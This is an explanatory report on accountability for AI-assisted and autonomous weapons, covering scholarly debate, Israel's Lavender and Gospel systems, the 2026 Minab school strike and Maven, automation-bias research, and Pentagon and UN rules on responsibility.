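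An officer can largely trust targeting software and still catch some of its errors. If the software is right about 95 targets in 100, it may be more accurate than the officer would be alone. But an officer who catches two of the five errors, without rejecting many correct targets, would still prevent two wrongful strikes. High average accuracy therefore doesn't show that removing the officer would be safe.

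### Schwarz and Renic on machines and moral judgement

The other reply, *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), is by Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, and Neil Renic, who specialises in the ethics of war. They accuse Heller of comparing real soldiers with an ideal machine, the reverse of his own complaint about the critics.

Schwarz and Renic examined two of the figures he had used to show what machines can do. One was an accuracy of 94.78 per cent in sorting photographs of consumer products, reported by the company that made the system. The other was a security product's ability to recognise certain weapons with nearly 95 per cent certainty, a figure they traced to a promotional video for a device meant for places such as shopping malls and hotels. Both figures are weak evidence of how a machine would perform in a street full of smoke, where fighters hide and try to deceive the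 sensors. Schwarz and Renic add that recognising human actions is especially difficult because camera angles and weather change the picture, and developers have too few recordings of violence to train their systems well.

These are good reasons to distrust the figures, but they don't show that machines can't improve. Schwarz and Renic accept that better data and hardware will probably solve some of the problems, but they call Heller's belief that autonomous weapons will one day outperform people morally "an article of faith".

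Schwarz and Renic's moral objection would remain even if the machines worked perfectly. They think Heller reduces a judgement about killing to a classification task. A weapon can detect a uniform without understanding that there is a person inside it or what it means to kill that person. Heller had argued that the weapon doesn't decide anything, because people have already decided which kinds of target it will attack. Schwarz and Renic doubt that choosing a category in advance, without knowing whom the weapon will find, is the same as deciding to kill someone in the moment.

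These critics of autonomous weapons argue that the law of war was made for fallible people who can understand an act of violence and take responsibility for it. A low error rate can't answer this objection, because the objection is about understanding and responsibility. Heller replies that anyone who rejects autonomous weapons on these grounds must be willing to reject them even if they would kill fewer civilians. People who think a death is worse when no one at the time understood it as a killing may accept the extra deaths, though the civilians who would die might disagree.

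### Testing, bias and the burden of proof

Heller's best answer to the charge that he puts too much faith in technology is to require the state that wants to use the weapon to prove that it can follow the law at least as well as soldiers in the particular kind of combat. He thinks states may soon be able to prove this for combat in the air and at sea, but that for close fighting in dense cities it could take decades or remain impossible. In 2023 he was more hopeful about cities, where he expected the accuracy of autonomous weapons eventually to give them a significant advantage. He also agrees that states must not leave the legal review of a weapon to the companies that sell it.

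This rule addresses Schwarz and Renic's warnings about exaggerated claims, provided someone enforces it. It also makes the lack of a benchmark, which Bo identifies, a more serious problem, because a state can't show that a weapon matches human soldiers unless it knows how well the soldiers do. Heller points to the psychological experiments and to statistics on how accurately soldiers shoot. In one US Army simulation, a quarter of 2,000 soldiers failed to reach the lowest qualifying standard of 23 hits out of 40. But shooting accuracy doesn't show whether soldiers choose the right targets.

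Trabucco and Heller had admitted in 2022 that nobody had systematically compared soldiers and machines. They proposed breaking each legal duty into mental tasks, measuring how well soldiers and machines perform them, and estimating how each might improve. In one of their scenarios, an attacker sees women cutting grass with metal sickles where enemy forces had attacked before. To avoid a wrongful attack, a soldier or a machine has to recognise civilian clothes, notice the absence of any military sign, understand what the women are doing and tell a sickle from a rifle.

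Researchers could show the same recordings of such scenes to crews and to a weapon's software, then count the errors each makes. That would give Heller's test a real human benchmark for identifying targets. The recordings wouldn't reproduce the fear of combat, and the state would usually be testing its own weapon in secret.

Heller argues that the critics' objections about testing and bias apply to soldiers too. No army can prepare its troops for every situation, and soldiers also have prejudices. Machines can train in more situations because they don't need food or sleep. Their training can also be more realistic in one respect, because human training has to recreate fear and no exercise can do that properly. He adds that scientists have already reduced bias in some civilian AI systems.

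Heller is right that imperfect testing is a problem for soldiers as well as machines. But even if a machine's training can leave out fear, it still has to simulate the smoke, damage and deception of war.

Heller doesn't directly answer Bo's argument about accountability. His reply covers technology, the comparison with humans, the nature of the law, humanity in war and human-machine teams, but it doesn't return to whether the existing accountability gap is an acceptable standard.

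### An example with 1,000 strikes

Heller wrote that the critical question was whether autonomous weapons would make "such unaccountable errors more often than human soldiers". The answer depends on what "more often" means, as an invented example shows.

Suppose people carry out 1,000 strikes, of which 40 are wrongful, and someone answers for four of them. Machines then carry out 1,000 similar strikes. Only 20 are wrongful, but nobody answers for any of them. Because the machines are faster, the army goes on to use them for 3,000 strikes, with the same error rate.

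| Invented figures | People | Machines, same number of strikes | Machines, three times as many strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Wrongful strikes | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Someone answers | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody answers | 36 | 20 | 60 |
| Share of wrongful strikes that nobody answers for | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Unanswered wrongful strikes per 1,000 strikes | 36 | 20 | 20 |

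If soldiers and machines carry out the same number of strikes, the machines do better on Heller's test because the number of wrongful strikes for which no one is held accountable falls from 36 with soldiers to 20 with machines. However, the chance that someone is held accountable for a wrongful strike also falls, from one in ten to zero.

At 3,000 strikes, the machines are still half as likely as people to get a given strike wrong. But the number of wrongful strikes has risen from 40 to 60, and nobody answers for any of them. The machines pass Heller's test if "more often" means per strike, but fail it if it means in total. Above 1,800 machine strikes, there are more wrongful strikes that nobody answers for than there are with people. Above 2,000, there are also more wrongful strikes in total.

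Whether the total is the right measure depends on why there are more strikes. If the extra 2,000 strikes replaced artillery fire that would have killed more civilians, the machines could still have reduced the harm. If the army is attacking people it would otherwise have left alone, civilians are worse off. Schwarz and Renic give some reason to expect more attacks, citing a report that people using Maven, the American targeting system, could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour.

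The army could match the human record fairly easily because that record is so poor. If someone answered for just two of the 20 wrongful machine strikes, the unanswered share would be the same 90 per cent. But if the army tripled its strikes, 60 would be wrongful, and someone would have to answer for 24 of them to keep the number unanswered at 36. That is 40 per cent, four times the human rate.

The error rate might also rise above 2 per cent. If officials face no consequences, they may test updates less carefully or use the weapon in places it wasn't built for. At 3.6 per cent, 1,000 machine strikes would include as many wrongful strikes that no one answered for as the human strikes did.

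The example also assumes that each strike is clearly the work of either people or machines, which Bo disputes. At 80 targets an hour, an officer has 45 seconds for each one. If the army counts every target the officer approves as a human decision, it reclassifies all 60 wrongful strikes as human. It then has someone to blame, even though the officer may have had no real chance to spot the errors.

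## AI-assisted target lists in Gaza and Iran, 2023 to 2026

In Gaza, Israeli intelligence officers say they spent less than 25 seconds on each person whom software had marked for attack, though the Israeli military disputes their account. In Iran, American missiles destroyed a primary school in the town of Minab on 28 February 2026, after an outdated record of the building had passed through the Maven Smart System. People approved the targets in both wars, and much of the argument is about how well they checked them.

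### Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli military has used at least two systems that help build target lists. One, the Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. In November 2023, the military wrote on its website that the system rapidly extracted intelligence and gave an analyst a recommendation, with the aim that it would completely match the analyst's own finding. Such a match could mean that the software is accurate or that the analyst has stopped disagreeing with it. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said that the military used to find 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day.

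Lavender is an AI system that marks people as potential targets. Most public claims about it come from an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who said they had been directly involved in using AI to find targets during the war.

According to these officers, the software first received information about known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. It learned what they had in common, such as their patterns of communication. It then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for the same features and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. Commanders set the minimum score for a target, so they could lengthen the list by lowering it. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", sent an alert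 when a man on the list entered his family home, where the air force often bombed him.

| Subject | The unnamed officers' account | The Israeli military's reply |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A system that rates how likely each person is to be a militant | A database for cross-referencing intelligence sources |
| People marked | Up to 37,000 | The database is not a list of people approved for attack |
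| Errors | About 10 per cent of those marked | No figure given |
| Human review | About 20 seconds per target | Analysts must verify each target independently |
| Civilian deaths accepted | 15 or 20 for one junior militant in the early weeks | Staff assess the expected harm for each target, and do not attack if it is excessive |

The military also said that it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. Both accounts include a database that combines intelligence on suspected militants, but they differ on whether software rated people and what analysts did next. On the second point, the military described its rules, while the officers described what they said happened, so the rules may have existed without anyone following them. Records of how long analysts spent on each file could settle this, but Israel has not published any.

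The officers said the 10 per cent figure came from a manual check of several hundred names, after which the army approved wide use of the list. If the rate held for all 37,000 people, the software wrongly marked about 3,700. This figure is not an estimate of wrongful deaths, because the military did not attack everyone on the list, and its strikes on homes also killed relatives and neighbours who were not on it.

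A 20-second review would have caught few of these errors. According to the officers, it mostly confirmed that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. This could save a woman whom the software had confused with a militant, but not a policeman whose calls resembled a fighter's or a man using a phone that had once belonged to a fighter. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

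The officers also described a policy decision that created the need for speed. In earlier wars, they said, the army had bombed people at home only if they were senior militants, and analysts had investigated each one at length. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the army extended the practice to junior members. It could not investigate tens of thousands of people that thoroughly, so it had to either automate the work or give up the policy.

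### Whether people check a machine's advice

Experiments on automation bias make the officers' account of routine approval plausible, though few of them resemble targeting. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and could change their answer after receiving advice they were told came from either AI or a human analyst. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People who knew a little about AI were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. An army that gives its operators only a short introduction to AI may therefore make them more prone to this bias.

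Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) used a more warlike task in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember which was which and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their minds. When it disagreed, they reversed their decision in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50, no better than guessing.

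Professional training doesn't remove the problem. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors, all trained to use AI, a set of medical cases with advice from a language model. Those who received some deliberately wrong advice scored about 73 per cent on their diagnoses, compared with 85 per cent for those whose advice contained no planted errors. Doctors are a better comparison for intelligence officers than members of the public are, but these doctors were working on written cases, with no enemy and no commander waiting for an answer.

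In all three experiments, the machine gave an assessment. People can also make mistakes when a machine fails to alert them to a problem. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this with students who monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation. When an automated aid failed to report events, students who had the aid responded correctly to only 59 per cent of them. Students without an aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of the same events, using the same gauge information. In a later experiment, the same researchers found that students made fewer such errors when told they would have to account for their performance. Officials have described a similar failure to alert people in the Minab case.

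### The strike on the Minab school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful force in Iran's military. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) identifies the neighbouring unit as a missile brigade. The school building had once belonged to the base. According to Just Security's legal analysis of the strike, *When Intelligence Fails*, the two were separated between 2013 and 2016. The school gained a fence, three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and walls decorated in blue and pink.

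*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) investigation published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, gives the fullest account of the morning of the strike. It was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. After bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, teachers in Minab phoned parents to collect their children. One father collected his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two young relatives, who said their own father was coming. He left with his son for the supermarket and heard the explosions ten minutes later.

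The weapon was the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that American ships launch at targets far inland. Sources differ on how many hit the school. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* cites officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, who said two. Just Security counts three and reports that the second struck a prayer room where the principal had moved pupils after the first. The AP could not verify the number. If there was time to see the result of the first missile, someone may have been able to stop the rest, so the inquiry needs to establish whether anyone reassessed the target between impacts.

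The missiles accurately hit the school building that planners had chosen, so the error was in the choice of target. The Reuters analysis in Aaj News' *Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years-long online presence* found that the school and at least six buildings in the Guard compound were the only places hit within five kilometres over three days. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that experts on a United Nations fact-finding mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact.

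The number of deaths is also disputed.

| Source | Dead | Children among the dead |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital doctors that day, according to a resident who spoke to the AP | At least 108, probably an undercount | No figure |
| Iranian state media, as reported by the AP | About 150 the next day, then 168 | No figure |
| Just Security | At least 165 | No figure |
| Los Angeles Times, June 2026 | Nearly 200 | About 120 |
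| Los Angeles Times, September 2026 | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| Airwars | 157 to 168, of whom 157 are named | 123 |

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) attributes a higher figure, at least 175, to Iranian state media. Early counts were hard to check because Iran restricted foreign journalists and shut down the internet. Amnesty could not corroborate the toll in March, and an Iranian-American journalist quoted in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* objected that only sources linked to the Iranian government had confirmed it. Airwars, a London research group, has since produced better evidence by spending months identifying victims from public sources, as described in its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. The children it named were all 13 or younger, and 26 of the 34 adults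 worked at the school.

### A record that nobody corrected

The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) cites people familiar with the inquiry, who said that an American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019. The analyst used a digital tool that had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Others reviewed the same building several times in the following years, but nobody updated the database.

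The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and staff often have to enter information by hand. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said the database had long-standing deficiencies. The Pentagon is replacing it with a more automated system called MARS but is years behind schedule. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, still treats the old database as authoritative for both target lists and no-strike lists. This could weaken a basic safeguard, because if both lists rely on a record in which a school is wrongly labeled a naval facility, comparing them won't expose the mistake.

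The military knew how to correct such records. From 2017, as relations between North Korea and Washington worsened, intelligence staff used new satellite images and other intelligence to update several thousand outdated North Korean targets, according to the Los Angeles Times. Updating the critical information took more than a year. In 1999, long before AI was used in targeting, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because it relied on an outdated map, according to Just Security.

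In early 2026, officers at CENTCOM, which ran the campaign, reportedly created coordinates for the Minab strike from Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the school as part of the base. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the UN mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without adequately verifying it. Both accounts may be true, since a report about a commander would seem more credible to staff who believed the building was military.

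### What Maven did and what people expected of it

Maven, a program made by the American software company Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data, which officers use to choose targets and plan strikes. Before earlier conflicts, staff had needed hours to list proposed targets and judge how each served the operation's aims. Officials involved in the inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that, before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. The school was entered into the system as a Guard facility, and it was among the recommended targets for the first day.

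The same officials said that some CENTCOM personnel relied too much on Maven's AI. These staff expected the system to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but the officials could not say where this expectation came from. The staff may have taken the absence of a warning to mean that someone or something had checked the record.

A Palantir spokesperson said that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was primarily responsible for the data, but added that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from the terms of the contract. Palantir has since built a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. It has already caught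 some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work.

The new function suggests that a useful check was feasible before the strike. It doesn't show that Palantir had promised one, and the company's denial may be correct under the contract. But that wouldn't explain why officers misunderstood a system they relied on to plan a war. Several former senior officers work for Palantir, some of them inside CENTCOM's headquarters, where they help keep the software running. Investigators could ask whether these employees knew what the officers expected, and whether anyone corrected the officers' misunderstanding.

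The opposing view is that this was an ordinary human error. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, who said that analysts had missed changes in satellite images and had either overlooked public information or failed to enter it in the database. A scan of Iranian business listings or a simple internet search would have revealed the school. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in much more information than people.

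That argument applies to an AI system tasked with looking for schools, and the officials' account suggests that Maven was not. Accounts also differ on what Maven's language model did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti says Claude scanned and summarised documents, and that language models could not yet make targeting decisions. In March, the Pentagon would neither confirm nor deny to Futurism that AI had played any role in the strike.

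The claims of human error and overreliance on AI are compatible, because some people left the record uncorrected and others may have trusted software to detect the error. Albergotti's sources spoke in March, when the formal inquiry had just begun. The officials quoted in September had taken part in the inquiry, so they were better placed to know how staff had used Maven. But they too were anonymous, and outsiders can't check their claim until the Pentagon publishes the evidence. If the officials are right, Minab is a real case of the shared errors that Bo described.

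### Checks that failed or never took place

Several people should have been able to stop the strike. Commanders can order optional target vetting, which would include reviewing any new images. One former senior intelligence official said it would be "unthinkable" to skip this vetting for the opening day of a campaign. The Los Angeles Times reported that CENTCOM vetted targets before the war, but according to The Decoder, it remains unclear whether the optional vetting took place.

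Reviewers would also have checked the targets in the day or two before the attack. Albergotti's military experts said that an anomaly would normally have prompted a request for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. But reviewers were unlikely to notice an anomaly unless they already had both sets of images in front of them. Military lawyers faced a similar difficulty because, as Just Security points out, a legal review that started from the wrong classification would not have exposed it. Adding more reviewers gives little protection if they all rely on the same record.

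Civilian harm specialists map the people and buildings around a target, estimate who is present and suggest ways to attack that are less dangerous to civilians. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that no such specialist had reviewed the Minab site. These reviews were not mandatory but had become routine in recent years.

One reason was that few specialists remained. The Biden administration had built up their teams after the Kabul strike, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of them. People with direct knowledge of the cuts said staffing in several teams fell by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20. CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one. Wes Bryant, who had worked at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the AP that the cuts also halted the center's work on updating the no-strike lists, which were already known to be out of date.

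Suppose a specialist needs about 15 minutes to compare a target's record with a recent satellite image and search for the site online. Checking 1,000 targets would then take 250 hours, which is just over three working days for ten people but more than six weeks for one. The old team might still have missed the school, and the Los Angeles Times says it is unclear whether a civilian harm review would have raised questions. But the evidence was easy to see in a 2018 satellite image, which shows bright walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

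Staff shortages were part of the explanation, but the officials said commanders had also chosen not to involve the specialists in planning and operations. Even the one remaining member of CENTCOM's team could have looked at a sample of the list, or buildings close to a town's streets.

### The order for an overwhelming assault

In late February, the Trump administration demanded an aerial assault that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. American and Israeli forces opened the war on 28 February and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds.

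The figure describes the pace of the attack and doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. Many people worked in parallel, and they did most of their work on fixed targets before the first missile was launched. The more relevant claim is that the order left less time to finalise the list. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the resulting urgency, together with old intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI, made the error possible.

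Commanders had a military reason to hurry, because striking many bases at once leaves the enemy fewer missiles to fire back. But they had less reason to rush the decision on this building than the crew of the Vincennes or a Patriot battery, who saw what looked like an attack approaching. The school had stood in the same place for years and could not move, so planners could have left it off the first day's list until someone had looked at a current image. That would have removed only one of more than 1,000 targets.

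A former Pentagon official, also unnamed, told the AP that the bombing was the natural result of the staff cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. This judgement about the climate Hegseth created is harder to prove than a missing link between two databases, and nobody has reported an order to ignore schools. But the people who set the pace and cut the staff had more control over how much checking was done than the officer who typed in the coordinates.

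According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's original Maven project, also holds the command responsible and sees no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He thinks the problem began before Hegseth's cuts, because targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

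### What would have been different without AI

On this evidence, the United States could have bombed the school even without AI. The database would still have listed the school as a naval facility, the analyst's note would still have been in a separate tool, and the civilian harm team would still have been down to one person. Several people reviewed the building after 2019 and failed to correct the record, so more human attention alone would not necessarily have saved the school.

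Staff who did not expect software to catch stale data might have looked for it themselves, which fits the experiment with the silent aid. Preparing the list would also have taken longer without Maven, so CENTCOM might have had to shorten it or begin later. The school might have stayed on even a shorter list, because planners had included it in the belief that it belonged to the Guard's navy, which ranked high among CENTCOM's targets.

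Better use of AI could also have prevented the strike. Software could compare every target with public maps and recent images, then send any discrepancies to a person. Some targeting experts want such automated checks, and in June the Pentagon announced a similar AI project. The check would have to be independent of the original record. Otherwise it could make an old error look well supported by analysis, as Just Security warns Maven may have done.

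If the unnamed officers are right, AI probably affected the choice of targets more in Gaza than at Minab. Minab was a known site with a false label, whereas Lavender would have listed thousands of people whom no analyst had previously singled out. Without Lavender, the army might have used a shorter list or bombed on even weaker evidence. It isn't possible to tell which from the officers' account, because the army adopted the policy of attacking junior militants at home at the same time as the system that made it practical.

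The number of strikes matters in both wars. Civilians benefit if people use the time that software saves to examine each target more closely, but each target gets less attention if commanders use that time to attack more targets with the same number of reviewers. In the Minab case, the time for preparing lists fell from hours to minutes while CENTCOM's civilian harm team lost nine of its ten members.

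### Who has answered for Minab

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike, according to officials quoted by the Los Angeles Times. By March, a preliminary military inquiry had found that outdated intelligence had probably led to it, according to the AP article *Outdated intel likely led US to carry out deadly strike* in the Daily Herald. CENTCOM then appointed a general from outside the command to conduct a full investigation. Hegseth promised to share the truth once the Pentagon had it.

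The investigator submitted a report in April, and CENTCOM was still reviewing it in June. In September, officials said it had been nearly complete for months. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military had also delayed a separate intelligence review. By contrast, the Pentagon accepted responsibility for the Kabul strike in less than a month. President Trump first suggested that Iran had hit the school, although Iran has no Tomahawks. In June he said, "I don't think it was us," and in July he doubted that anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

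In March, over 120 Democrats in Congress wrote to Hegseth about the use of AI in the strikes and asked whether the Pentagon would investigate the attack as a war crime. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, told members in May that he was committed to transparency. On 13 July, lawmakers publicly demanded the Pentagon's findings on the school strike, as Stewart and Ali reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, also told the AP that Congress had received too little information.

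On 17 September, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran said there were reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians, which is a war crime. According to The Straits Times, the mission concluded that the United States had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and had acted recklessly. It reached a similar conclusion about an attack in the town of Lamerd on the same day as that strike, which CENTCOM denies carrying out. In the same report, the mission accused Iran's authorities of crimes against humanity during their crackdown on protesters.

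The mission's standard of "reasonable grounds" is lower than the proof a criminal court needs, and its report is not legally binding. The White House dismissed the report, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. An earlier article in Just Security said a war crime would be difficult to prove because nobody in the targeting chain appeared to have known that the building was a working school. The report and the article differ partly over whether recklessness is enough. Knowledge was also divided between the analyst, who knew about the changes in 2019, and the commanders, who knew about the attack in 2026. The mission could say that the United States was aware of the risk, but a prosecutor would have to show that a particular person was aware of it.

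Just Security suggests that dereliction of duty would be an easier charge to prove, because negligence can be enough under American military law. A court martial could convict someone who failed in a duty to update or verify the record, without proof of intent to hit a school. The charge applies only to people in uniform, so it could not be used against a minister who cut the review staff or a company that built the software. It might also make a junior analyst a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures mostly outside their control. The Pentagon has not announced this charge against anyone.

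Hegseth came closer to a formal penalty than any other official. In November, Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, introduced eight articles of impeachment against him. One accused him of foreseeably causing the deaths at the school by dismantling the protections for civilians, according to CBS News' *Why is Hegseth facing impeachment?* Hegseth called the effort a "farce". On 10 November, the House voted 211 to 204 to send the resolution to a committee, which effectively killed it, according to CBS News' *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution*. The vote covered all eight articles, most of them about other matters such as starting the war without congressional approval, so it wasn't a verdict on Minab.

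Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027 and could revive the impeachment. They are also preparing wide-ranging investigations of the war, according to Yeni Safak's *US Army major files whistleblower complaint over Iran strike that killed six*. A committee with subpoena power could obtain the Minab report and Maven's records of who opened the school's file and what the system showed them.

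## Rules on responsibility for autonomous weapons, 2012 to November 2026

Since 2012, governments have tried to decide in advance who is responsible when a weapon chooses its own target. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The main texts are a Pentagon directive, several international declarations and, since September 2026, a UN list of elements for a possible future agreement. These texts are clear that people remain responsible but much vaguer about which people, and no outside body enforces any of them.

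### The Pentagon's directive

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that a person has selected. Both kinds must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...".

The directive doesn't define "appropriate". American officials have explained that the right level of human judgement over the use of force varies with the weapon and the circumstances, and that this judgement doesn't require manual control of the weapon. An officer who decides where, when and against what kind of target to launch may therefore satisfy the directive even if nobody approves each attack. This is close to Filler's view that commanders exercise control by setting the limits within which a system works.

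Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons, once before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. Under the 2023 version, the reviewers include the under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They look for evidence that the weapon works in realistic tests and stays within the time and area its commander sets. If it can't stay within those limits, it must stop or ask an operator for instructions. Lawyers must also review the weapon.

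Under this process, identifiable officials must decide whether to approve a weapon on the evidence available at the time, which would help investigators in a case like that of the bus. But the process exempts supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, which is how crews use Aegis and Patriot. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review when the military need is urgent.

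Under the directive, people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. The directive binds Pentagon personnel, and their superiors can discipline them for ignoring it. It gives victims no right to sue. The Pentagon can rewrite it without Congress's consent, though a 2023 law requires it to notify congressional committees of any change within 30 days. The Pentagon doesn't routinely publish which weapons it has reviewed, so outsiders can't judge how strict the reviews are.

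### Principles without penalties, 2018 to 2023

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. They gave the subject to a group of governmental experts, whose guiding principles first appeared in the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). The member states adopted the experts' recommendations in November 2019, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

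Two of the eleven principles deal directly with accountability. People must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because they cannot transfer accountability to a machine. States must also ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using these weapons, including by operating them within a responsible chain of human command.

The principles rule out blaming the machine, as do Sparrow and most of his critics, but they don't help to choose among the people. In the bus case, the engineer, the lieutenant, the colonel and the minister all belong to a human chain of responsibility, and each could blame someone else in it. The principles are also not legally binding, and nobody checks whether states follow them.

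At the convention's review conference in December 2021, many states wanted to start negotiating rules, but others, including Russia and the United States, opposed this. The conference agreed only that the experts should meet for another ten days in 2022 and report by consensus (United Nations, 2022). The experts' 2022 report recognised that a state is responsible for wrongful acts involving autonomous weapons (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*), which was already the law.

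The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published a revised version that November. More than 50 governments have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. The endorsing governments accept that military AI must be used accountably and within a responsible human chain of command. They also agree to review its legality, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, keep documentation that auditors can examine, and train personnel to recognise its limits and avoid automation bias.

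The declaration is broader than the UN talks because it covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, so it would apply to software like Maven. But it is a political promise with no inspections, compulsory reports or penalties, so a government that broke it would risk only embarrassment if the breach were discovered.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

In 2023, the CCW's members told the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to a report by the United Nations (2025). The experts could therefore draft the contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be a treaty. They met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

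The United Nations' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), the draft they had been working from the previous winter, shows how the wording on accountability had developed since 2019. Under this draft, "states, parties to armed conflict, and individuals" remain responsible and accountable at all times for their decisions about these weapons. The "parties" can include a rebel group. Because the draft tied responsibility to decisions, the lieutenant would answer for launching the munition and the minister for approving it, even though neither of them chose the bus.

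A second paragraph of the section mentioned a chain of human command and control, and a third listed further measures. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed much of this in March but argued that accountability means little unless people have meaningful control over the weapon. Elsewhere, the draft called for realistic tests, training for operators and commanders, and measures against automation bias.

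Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group of experts, softened the text in the last week. Most of what follows comes from automatic transcripts, which are not official UN records, so the speakers' exact words are less certain than their positions. In a transcript from 3 September (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026), he explained that he had deleted one paragraph because states could not agree on whether to use "shall", which sounded like a treaty, or "should", which might weaken existing duties. Austria regretted losing the paragraph, which dealt with manufacturing and other issues.

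The chair also changed three paragraphs near the end, which appear to be the ones on accountability. He adjusted two of them to reflect states' different legal obligations. He cut one of those two down to what he considered essential, so that it would not dictate to states or interfere in their internal matters. This is a serious limitation, because governments regard disciplining an officer and investigating a strike as internal matters.

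The following week, the chair presented the adopted report to the committee preparing the November review conference. He listed responsibility and accountability among the subjects the report covered, according to a transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. France said the report set out the idea of accountability, but that putting it into practice was among the points that still needed work. This suggests that the elements leave open much of what an investigator would need to know, such as which records the military must keep, who examines them and what happens afterwards.

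Some delegations had wanted the draft to say more about records. In January, participants in the talks complained that it had lost earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. On 2 September, Mexico welcomed the introduction of predictability, explainability and traceability, according to the United Nations' record of the session, *6th Meeting* (2026). Traceability matters most after a wrongful strike, because it lets investigators connect the attack with the software version, the mission limits and the person who set them.

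### Whether control has to be human

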